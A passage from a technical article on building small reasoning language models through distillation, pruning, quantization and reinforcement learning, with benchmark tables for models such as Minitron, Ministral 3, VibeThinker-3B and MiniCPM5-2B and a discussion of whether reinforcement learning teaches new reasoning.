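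DeepSeek's early experiments support this view. Before building R1, the lab tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on its own 7B dense model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model. The models' answers grew longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. Only models with 32B or more parameters improved substantially. DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

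The best reply comes from another experiment in the same paper. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math 7B. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could hardly have copied long traces from such models. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. DeepSeek's own model of the same size had failed, so size alone cannot have been the obstacle. Qwen2-Math had been trained on much more mathematics, which gave it knowledge that reinforcement learning could build on.

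The model still had teachers in part, because Alibaba's training text for Qwen2-Math included mathematics written by other Qwen2 models. It also scored 22.3%, far below the 55.5% of DeepSeek's distilled 7B student, although that student started from a newer base model.

*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports a much larger gain. Its method raised Qwen3 8B from 19.5% to 66.0%, while ordinary reinforcement learning left the model at about 20%. The average answer grew from about 3,900 tokens to 17,600. But Qwen3 8B had already learned to reason at length from larger Qwen3 models. Its short answers at the start suggest that this ability was switched off, so the training may have largely restored it.

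R1's history suggests more generally that large models are helpful but not indispensable. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero using automatic checks of its answers and their format, without reasoning traces from a teacher, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model improved by trying solutions and keeping what worked. Size helps because a stronger base model succeeds more often by chance. With the 16 attempts per problem that DeepSeek gave R1-Zero, a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts has an 81% chance of at least one success. A model that solves it once in a thousand has a chance of under 2% and usually learns nothing from the problem. Easier problems, better base training or many more attempts could improve the weaker model's chances, but labs have little reason to run such a search when a good teacher is available.

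## What does cutting down a trained model preserve, and what does it lose?

Pruning deletes layers, or parts of layers, from a trained network. Developers can often remove half of a model's parameters this way and keep most of its score on a multiple-choice exam by retraining it on far less text than a new model would need. Written arithmetic suffers more, and long reasoning can break down after only two or three layers are removed. How much reasoning ability the model recovers depends on the retraining.

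### The Minitron recipe

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how NVIDIA cut Nemotron-4, a 15B model trained on 8 trillion tokens, down to 8B and 4B models called Minitron.

A transformer layer contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and thousands of units, each of which computes one number. Each position in the list of numbers that represents a token is called a channel. To find out which heads, units and channels matter, the team ran 1,024 text samples through the model and recorded how strongly each one responded. The score of a unit is

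score = √( Σ (average of |a| over the tokens of a text)² )

where a is the unit's activation and the sum runs over the texts. A unit that averages 0.3 on one text and 0.4 on another scores 0.5. Heads and channels get their scores in the same way. This only requires running the model, which takes much less memory than computing how each parameter affects the loss.

For whole layers, the team either removed a layer and measured how much worse the predictions became, or used a quicker score:

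block importance = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a layer that hardly changes its input scores close to zero.

The team then deleted the lowest-scoring parts, which leaves an ordinary network with smaller matrices. Since an 8B model can have many shapes, they briefly retrained 15 candidates on 1.8 billion tokens each. They picked the best and retrained it on 94 billion tokens to match the original model's next-token probabilities.

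| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B (parent) | 8 trillion | 66.6 | 48.5 | 35.4 |
| Minitron 8B | 94 billion | 63.8 | 51.3 | 31.6 |
| Nemotron-3 8B, from scratch | 3.8 trillion | 54.7 | 24.0 | 20.7 |
| Minitron 4B | 94 billion | 58.6 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| Phi-2 2.7B, from scratch | 1.4 trillion | 57.5 | 55 | 50 |

Minitron 8B scored 3 points lower than its parent on MMLU and no lower on GSM8K. It easily beat Nemotron-3 8B, which was trained on 40 times as many tokens, but Nemotron-3 belongs to an older generation, so the comparison overstates the benefit of pruning. Minitron 4B kept 88% of its parent's MMLU score but only half of its GSM8K score. Microsoft's Phi-2, which is smaller than Minitron 4B, scored more than twice as high on GSM8K.

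Muralidharan and colleagues also compared ways of making a 4B model with equal compute. A model trained from scratch on 150 billion tokens and a pruned model with ordinary retraining both scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing. A pruned model that learned from the teacher scored 38%, even though running the teacher used enough of the compute to limit training to 100 billion tokens. Pruning in two steps, from 15B to 8B and then to 4B, raised this to 42%. On MMLU, then, the inherited parameters helped little without a teacher. They helped more on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of an everyday story, where the pruned model with ordinary retraining scored 51%, compared with 46% for the model trained from scratch.

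### Fewer layers or narrower ones

A developer can shrink a model to a given size by removing layers or by narrowing every layer. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan et al., 2024) applies each method to Llama 3.1 8B. One 4.5B model kept 16 of the 32 layers at full width. The other kept all 32 layers but had 3,072 channels instead of 4,096, and 9,216 units per layer instead of 14,336. Both were retrained with the same teacher on 94 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original Llama. NVIDIA did not have Meta's training data, so it first fine-tuned the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of its own data.

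| | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 full-width layers | 32 narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, base model | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K, base model | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| GSM8K, after instruction tuning | 83.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| HumanEval, after instruction tuning | 72.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| Speed relative to the original | 1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The base versions of the two pruned models differ by 2 points on MMLU but 24 on GSM8K. Because they have the same parent, size and amount of retraining, this is good evidence that arithmetic depends on depth, in line with the experiments on looped networks. Further training on mathematics, code and instructions reduced the GSM8K gap to 9 points, so part of the damage was repairable.

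The shallow model is faster because layers must run one after another, while a graphics card can do most of the work within a layer in parallel. So developers who care about speed still have a reason to remove layers.

### Small models made by pruning

Several well-known small models began as larger ones. The deeper the cut, the more retraining they generally had:

| Small model | Parent | Parameters removed | Retraining tokens |
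|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B | Nemotron-4 15B | 47% | 94 billion |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B (base) | Nemotron Nano 2 12B | 28% | About 480 billion |
| Ministral 3 14B, 8B and 3B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 42%, 67% and 88% | 1 to 3 trillion |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 60% and 85% | Up to 9 trillion |

NVIDIA wanted a reasoning model that could handle 128,000 tokens of text on a graphics card with 22 GiB of memory, but the parameters of its 12B model alone would not fit. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the company first tested how many of the model's 62 layers it could remove. After a short retraining, average reasoning accuracy was 51% with 56 layers, 47% with 54 and 45% with 52. NVIDIA kept 56 layers and narrowed them to save the rest of the memory it needed.

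| Base model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 2 12B (parent) | 78.2 | 91.7 | 83.5 | 56.7 |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B | 74.5 | 91.4 | 80.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4 | 84.0 | 55.4 | 20.0 |

The 9B model's lead over Qwen3 8B on MATH comes from its parent, which was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Cutting the model down barely lowered its performance on grade-school problems, but on AIME the number of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 17 to 9. The test had only 30 problems, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. NVIDIA reports that the finished reasoning version, which had further training, is comparable to the 12B model on most benchmarks.

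*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral pruned a 24B model to 14B and retrained it, then pruned and retrained the result to get an 8B model, and repeated this to get a 3B model. The 24B model was the teacher throughout.

| Base model | MMLU-Redux | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B (parent) | 82.7 | 79.3 | 55.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.0 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
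| Ministral 3 8B | 79.3 | 68.1 | 62.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 73.5 | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.4 | 63.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and TriviaQA tests recall of facts. All three pruned models beat their parent on MATH. Deleting parameters can hardly have caused that, so the retraining must have. Mistral found that using an instruction-tuned teacher greatly improved mathematics but barely improved factual knowledge. The TriviaQA score fell by 21% from the 14B model to the 3B one, while the MATH score fell by 11%, so factual recall declined more than mathematics.

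Ministral 3 3B beat the larger Qwen3 4B on both tests after training on at most a twelfth as many tokens, not counting those used to train its parent model. After reasoning training, it scored 72.1% on AIME 2025, against 69.7% for a 4B Qwen3 model, but trailed on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 53.4% to 60.1%.

Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, then training the smaller models on the output probabilities of the 8B and 70B models. This training used 9 trillion tokens, more than half as many as the 8B model was trained on. But the 1B base model still did far worse than Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K, so starting from a capable model and retraining at length were evidently not enough to preserve arithmetic ability at that size.

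### Facts or reasoning: which goes first?

Two early studies seem to give opposite answers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of consecutive layers whose input and output were most alike, as measured by

distance = arccos(cosine similarity) ÷ π

Gromov and colleagues removed a block of layers from each model and repaired the model with light fine-tuning, on at most 328 million tokens. The Llama 2 models kept nearly their full MMLU scores until 45% to 55% of their layers were gone, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral 7B and at 20% for the Qwen models. But on GSM8K, Llama 2 70B got worse as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggested that the shallow layers hold most of the knowledge, while the deeper ones do more complicated computations.

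In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that removing parameters damaged models' recall of facts sooner than their ability to use information in the prompt. They set individual parameters to zero throughout the network and kept the number of layers the same. Models with 13B to 33B parameters lost over 5% of their accuracy on TriviaQA once more than about 30% of their parameters were removed. When the prompt contained the answer, the models tolerated the removal of 50% to 60%. With 60% removed, they could still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt. Separately trained models of different sizes showed the same pattern.

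One team removed whole layers, which leaves the network with fewer rounds of computation for each token. The other zeroed parameters throughout the network, which keeps all the rounds but leaves less room for facts, because each parameter can store only a limited number of them.

The two studies also tested different abilities. MMLU offers four options, so a model only needs to recognise the right answer, whereas Jin and colleagues required it to produce an exact name from memory. Their prompt tasks needed only a lookup or a simple rule, while a GSM8K problem requires a chain of calculations. The studies do not contradict each other when "knowledge" and "reasoning" refer to these narrower abilities.

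This explanation fits the two pruned versions of Llama, where removing layers hurt arithmetic much more than narrowing them did. But arithmetic depends on more than depth, since Minitron 4B's GSM8K score halved even though the model kept all 32 of its parent's layers.

### Pruning models that think at length

Reasoning models may be more vulnerable to losing layers because they write thousands of tokens, and an error in any of them can spread. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3 8B. Its AIME 2024 score was close to zero once 10% of the layers, or about four of 36, were gone, while its MMLU score declined only gradually. When they varied the model's thinking limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens, versions missing two or three layers gained almost nothing from the extra tokens.

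Many of the damaged traces repeated themselves. One pruned 7B model, for example, kept writing "Therefore, 17 divides 83521-17". Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 reasoning traces restored only part of the lost ability.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* that repetition was only part of the problem. They asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and looked only at the first token of the answer, so the models had no chance to repeat themselves. Removing a quarter of the layers reduced average accuracy across three model families from 72.5% to 29%. Fine-tuning on answers from the unpruned models raised it to 51.1%. In a word problem, one pruned model set up the steps correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

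They also tested NVIDIA's 16-layer Llama. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K after their fine-tuning, which they took as a sign that even 94 billion tokens of distillation may not restore reasoning. But NVIDIA's own tuning, which included mathematics and code, brought the same network to 71.1%. The test conditions differed somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from the training data, so the missing layers cannot have been the main obstacle.

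Zeroing individual parameters does a different kind of damage. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested small reasoning models pruned this way, including DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, on MATH-500 problems that the original models had solved. When 60% of the 7B model's parameters were removed instead of 50%, wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%, but traces that never ended rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. Of the unfinished traces at 60%, 41% already contained the correct answer, typically after about 2,100 of the 16,384 tokens allowed.

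Giving the pruned models four times as many tokens hardly improved their accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues compared the internal states of traces that finished with those of traces that looped, then shifted the pruned model's state toward finishing. This improved accuracy without retraining, so some of the apparent loss of reasoning was an inability to stop.

Pruning still reduces accuracy on harder problems. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost 3 points on MATH-500 and 14 on AIME. Its reasoning also became 25% longer on AIME and doubled on GSM8K, from 386 to 799 tokens. A model that writes twice as many tokens saves computation only if each token takes less than half as much, so pruning a reasoning model can save less than its new size suggests.

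### Fewer bits instead of fewer parameters

Quantizing a model from 16 bits to 4 saves about as much memory as cutting Nemotron-4 from 15B parameters to 4B. It also tends to do less harm than cutting parameters, and common methods need no long retraining. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), researchers at Huawei tested DeepSeek's distilled models, from 1.5B to 70B, on mathematics, science and programming. They found that storing the parameters in 4 bits could be lossless if the activations stayed at 16 bits, but that going lower risked reducing accuracy.

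Quantization hurts small models more. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3 4B lost more than 4 points on AIME 2025 at 4 bits, and that quantizing to 3 bits caused further losses on difficult reasoning tasks. Scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense fell less. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) also found smaller models more vulnerable. Losses averaged 7% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH across several methods, and the quantized models often failed completely on AIME.

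The method matters too, which may explain why some of these results are so much worse than Huawei's. Activations are particularly hard to compress. *CodeQuant2* (2026) tested earlier methods with both parameters and activations quantized to 4 bits, and they still caused large drops on AIME for Qwen3 reasoning models.

4-bit storage is therefore usually the better first step for fitting a model into a phone's memory. Pruning becomes more useful when that doesn't save enough memory, or when the model also has to do less arithmetic per token.

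### Was the large network necessary?

Pruning results suggest that a large network can be easier to train than a small one, even when the skill it learns doesn't need all of its parameters. Minitron 8B matched its 15B parent on GSM8K with about half the parameters, after retraining on little more than 1% as many tokens as the parent was trained on. After 1.8 billion tokens of training, an 8B network that inherited its parameters from the 15B model had a loss of 2.05, compared with 3.95 for one that started with random parameters.

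But the retraining figure leaves out the parent. In Muralidharan and colleagues' calculation, training 15B, 8B and 4B models separately on the same number of tokens costs 4.4, 2.5 and 1.2 units of compute, or 8.1 in total. Training only the largest and pruning it twice costs

4.4 + (2.5 + 1.2) ÷ 40 ≈ 4.5

which is 1.8 times cheaper. Counting the work of the teacher would change this only slightly. For a lab that wants only the 8B model, however, pruning costs 4.5 units and training from scratch costs 2.5. With the difference, the lab could train the 8B model on about 14 trillion tokens instead of 8 trillion.

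NVIDIA did not run that comparison, so its results don't show that a small network could never have learned the same things directly. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that the 6 trillion extra tokens would close only about a fifth of the gap in loss between the 8B and 15B models. It is therefore plausible that the large parent helped, but the formula cannot predict how close a pruned model would come to the 15B model's loss.

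The argument that a cut-down model keeps what the original learned is strongest for moderate cuts. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that NVIDIA reduced a 56B model to 47B with almost no loss of accuracy, using about 300 times fewer tokens than training from scratch would take. At the other extreme, the 1B model in Llama 3.2 was retrained on up to 9 trillion tokens, so it is hard to say how much of its ability still came from the parameters it inherited.

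Results on difficult problems also weaken the case. The base version of Nemotron Nano 2 had only 28% fewer parameters than its parent but solved about half as many AIME problems. Either the parent was using those parameters or the retraining was too short to rebuild the skill in a smaller network. In NVIDIA's 16-layer Llama, a skill that seemed lost after one kind of retraining returned after another, so a low score soon after pruning is weak evidence that a small network cannot hold the skill.

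## What do reinforcement learning and longer thinking add to a small model?

Reinforcement learning can double a small model's score on competition mathematics if the model already solves some of the training problems. Repeated attempts and checking add a few more points. Both gains come with long answers, and a small model that writes 100,000 tokens can use as much computation as a much larger model that answers briefly.

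### Rewarding a model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known integer answer or a programming task with tests. It doesn't need human-written solutions, because the model writes several attempts at each problem and the program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

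Most recipes for small models use some version of group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same problem and computes its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, including those in mistaken steps of an attempt that reached the right answer. If only 1 of the 8 had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so right attempts count for more when they are rarer.

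For each token, training compares the new probability with the one the model gave it when it wrote the attempt. It maximises the average of

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

where the ratio is the new probability divided by the old one, and the clipped ratio must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With a typical ε of 0.2, training gains nothing by making a token in a right attempt more than 20% more probable before the model writes fresh attempts. This keeps a few lucky answers from changing the model too much.

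If all 8 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 8 are right. How often a group gives any signal therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the model:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Groups of 8 that give a signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

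### Why weak models start with a teacher's traces

A small base model is usually near the bottom of this table. The Chinese social-media company Weibo built its first small reasoning model on Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that this base model scored 6.7% on AIME 2024, 0.6% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and 0.0% on LiveCodeBench. On problems like those in the HMMT, at most about one in 20 groups of 8 answers would contain a right one. On the programming problems, reinforcement learning would have almost no right answers to reward.

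Developers therefore usually train a small model on reasoning traces from a stronger one first. Once the model solves a fair share of problems, reinforcement learning can improve it a lot. *JustRL* (2025) applied a deliberately simple form of reinforcement learning to the 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Over 4,000 training steps, the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 28% to 58%, slightly above the score of DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. The 1.5B model had already learned from R1's traces, so the 30-point gain came from reinforcement learning.

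The MiniCPM RL Team trained MiniCPM5-2B with reinforcement learning, starting from a version that could already reason at length. The model attempted each problem 8 times, with up to 128,000 tokens per attempt. Even so, between 55% and 70% of these groups of 8 attempts gave no training signal because the problem was too hard or too easy.

### VibeThinker-3B

Weibo's first model, VibeThinker-1.5B, scored 74.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% for the original DeepSeek-R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, built on the same base model as VibeThinker, scored 22.7%. VibeThinker's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about 3,900 GPU hours, which would cost $7,800 to rent.

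In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a larger successor with a longer training recipe. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming, and collected problems with reliable answers or tests. They rewrote these into new problems, had strong teacher models solve each one several times, and used the most common answer as the reference. They kept several correct traces per problem so that the student would train on different methods.

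The student trained on this material in two stages, first making five passes through the whole collection. For the second stage, Weibo dropped all traces shorter than 5,000 tokens and had VibeThinker-1.5B try each remaining problem 8 times. Weibo kept only the problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong at least 6 times, and the student made two more passes through those.

During both stages, the team regularly saved the model and tested each saved version on problems from different fields. For each field, it chose the version that solved the most problems when given several attempts at each, even if another version solved more with a single attempt. It then merged the parameters of the chosen versions. For VibeThinker-1.5B, the fields were algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and the merge was a simple average. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model writes, so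 a model with a wider range of methods gives it more kinds of solutions to reward.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, Weibo gives more weight to problems that the model solves about half the time. If p is the share of right attempts in a group, each advantage is multiplied by

weight = exp(−γ × D), with D = p ln(p ÷ 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.5)

D is zero when half the attempts are right and grows towards either extreme. If the constant γ is 5, for example, a problem with 2 right attempts out of 8 gets a weight of 0.52, and one with a single right attempt gets 0.21. This weighting reduces the single right attempt's advantage from 2.65 to about 0.55, which is less than the 0.90 for each right attempt on the other problem. GRPO normally gives rarer successes larger advantages, and a large γ reverses this. Training becomes steadier, but problems at the very edge of what the model can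 do have less influence.

During training, Weibo limited VibeThinker-1.5B's answers to 16,000 tokens and later 32,000, which saved computation. When Weibo tried starting the 3B model with a short limit, the model learned to cut its reasoning short, and raising the limit later did not fully undo the damage. Xu and colleagues suspect that the short limit had mostly removed bad habits from the 1.5B model, while the 3B model had fewer to remove because it had learned from cleaner data. They therefore gave the 3B model a 64,000-token limit from the start.

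After the model had become accurate at mathematics, a further stage taught it to be brief. Among the right answers to a problem, shorter ones get a slightly higher reward and longer ones a slightly lower one:

new reward = 1 + 0.2 × (s − mean s) ÷ largest difference from the mean

Here s is 1 divided by the answer's length, and the mean covers only correct answers. Two correct answers of 10,000 and 20,000 tokens would get rewards of 1.2 and 0.8. Wrong answers still get 0, so the model cannot gain by shortening a wrong answer. The group's average reward stays the same.

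After mathematics, reinforcement learning continued with programming and then science. Weibo then trained a single student model on correct traces from the versions saved after each of these three stages, a step known as self-distillation. It gave priority to traces to which the student assigned fairly low probability, since the student could learn more from them. It left out the least probable traces, which often had formatting errors or other faults. A final round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow instructions.

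The resulting scores, in percent, are close to those of models hundreds of times larger:

| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4B | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 77.5 | 54.9 | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 120B | 93.2 | 75.6 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
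| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Undisclosed | 95.1 | 78.5 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 |

These larger models score almost the same on AIME 2026 but differ more on IMO-AnswerBench, where VibeThinker-3B scores 76.4%, 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro and 28 points ahead of Qwen3.5 4B. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model in Weibo's comparison to pass that score, about seven months before VibeThinker-3B came out. Other small models show similar lags on popular exams.

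Weibo also tested VibeThinker-3B on eight LeetCode programming contests held between April 25 and May 31, 2026. Each contest had four problems, and each model submitted four independent Python solutions to each problem. VibeThinker-3B passed with 123 of its 128 submissions, compared with 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 124 for Gemini 3 Flash, 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. Four of its five failures came in one contest in which seven other models also failed exactly four times, probably on the same problem. With only 32 problems, a difference of a few submissions means little, but the model can evidently write working programs for recent problems.

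The first VibeThinker model scored 50.4% on HMMT 2025, and the second scored 89.3%. The second had twice as many parameters, but it also had a different base model, better data and more stages of training, so the comparison does not show how much the extra parameters contributed. Weibo attributes the model's weaker results on science questions to its limited capacity to store knowledge.

### MiniCPM5-2B

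OpenBMB's MiniCPM5-2B, from September 2026, is easier for outsiders to study because the lab has published a version of the model from the end of each training stage, along with much of the training data. OpenBMB says it first trained the model on 400 billion tokens of reasoning and chat examples, about ninety times as much text as in DeepSeek's collection of R1 traces.

OpenBMB then used reinforcement learning to make 16 expert models, each for an area such as mathematics, programming or writing. Five specialise in agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. On-policy distillation then combined the 16 experts into one student model by comparing its probabilities with the relevant expert's across the whole vocabulary, not just for the chosen tokens. Together, reinforcement learning and distillation raised scores by an average of 11 points on reasoning and general tests and 7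 on agent tasks.

Plain GRPO gives every token in a long answer the same credit, even though only a few are decisive. For the mathematics expert, the MiniCPM RL Team therefore added a critic, which learns to estimate at each point in an answer how likely the answer is to end well. A token that raises the estimate gets more credit than one that lowers it. With plain GRPO, the expert's AIME 2025 score rose from about 61% to 74% in 150 steps and then stayed there for the next 250. With the critic, it reached 81% by step 334, using the same data and amount of computation.

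In OpenBMB's own tests, the finished MiniCPM5-2B scores 86.5% on AIME 2026 and 69.1% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 82.7% and 56.4% for Qwen3.5 4B. The two models are about equal on HMMT 2026, and Qwen is 4 points ahead on MATH-500. VibeThinker-3B scores higher than either on AIME and LiveCodeBench, but it is a specialist, whereas MiniCPM5-2B is also meant to search the web and repair software.

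### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning does not give models new reasoning capacity. They compared base models, mostly between 7B and 32B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions did better in a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On this view, reinforcement learning makes solutions that the model could already write more likely and loses some of the rarer ones. Distillation had a different effect, as a distilled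 7B model solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each got.

One objection is that a model can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest AIME problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of six problems, and the trained model had one to four of six. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance.

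Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, obtained similar results with smaller models. They trained Qwen3 base models with GRPO and no teacher traces, then tested them on 120 AIME problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once:

| Attempts | Qwen3 4B, base | Qwen3 4B, trained | Qwen3 8B, base | Qwen3 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
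| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 27.3 | 42.6 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

After training, the 4B model does about as well in one attempt as it did before in four, if someone can recognise the right answer among the four. Its answers are also twice as long, at about 6,500 tokens, so the reduction in total text is closer to half.

Zhang and colleagues then let the 4B base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90% of the improvement in pass@1. Starting the base model's answers with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. Most of the ability was evidently present before training. Yet the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for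 the trained model alone. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than one would infer from its own pass@256, although this does not prove that it had learned any new method.

In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that the resulting model could solve some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. In Weibo's comparison, the ProRL model scores 33.3% on AIME 2025, up from 22.7% for the starting model.

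Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, showed that very little help from a teacher model can change the result. They tested five models with 7B or 8B parameters. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on teacher traces for 20 of them, and returned to GRPO. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. But the models may have learned new ways of solving problems from the teacher, so this result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

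The more basic disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities by improving simple steps that a model can then combine. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about 6 times in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises accuracy on each step to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem in about 35% of attempts. On this view, the ability to solve the problem is new in practice, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

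For small models trained with ordinary GRPO on competition problems, the measurements mostly support Yue and colleagues. Coverage at 256 attempts barely changes, and coverage at 64 attempts stayed level when Alibaba trained an 8B Qwen3 model this way. But users usually want one answer, so making a rare solution reliable still helps them.

### Voting and checking

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it use more computation while it answers, without changing its parameters. Snell, Lee and colleagues made the modern case for this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). With equal computation, a small model given more time to answer could beat one about 14 times as large on problems that the small model sometimes solved without the extra time. On the hardest problems, the larger model did better.

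The simplest method is majority voting, in which the model answers each problem many times and its most common answer is used. This works when the right answer comes up more often than any one wrong answer. On the four years of AIME problems that Zhang and colleagues used, voting among 16 answers raised the 4B base model's average score from 10.0% to 16.7% and the trained model's from 19.3% to 25.8%. At least one of the 16 answers was right on 30% of the problems for the base model and 40% for the trained model, so voting gave only about a third of the gain possible from picking a right answer whenever there was one.

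The base model wrote about 52,000 tokens for its 16 answers to each problem, but the winning answer was still less likely to be right than a single 6,500-token answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Power sampling, which searches for answers with a higher overall probability under the base model, raised the 4B model's MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after training. It brought no consistent gain on AIME.

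A verifier, which is a program or model that judges each attempt, can do better than a simple vote because it can select a well-supported answer even if it is not the most common one. For programming, the verifier can run tests. In mathematics, it is often another language model or the same one in a different role.

VibeThinker-3B checks its own work with a method called claim-level reliability assessment. It first writes 32 solutions to a problem and extracts five claims from each on which the result depends. It then tries to confirm or refute each claim. A solution's reliability is

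r = (share of its claims that pass)⁵

A solution scores 1 if all five of its claims are confirmed, 0.33 if four are, and 0.08 if three are. The method adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. One solution with five confirmed claims therefore outweighs ten that agree on another answer but have only three confirmed claims each. Checking five short claims also takes far fewer tokens than rereading a whole trace.

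| Test | One attempt | With claim checking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.4 | 96.7 |
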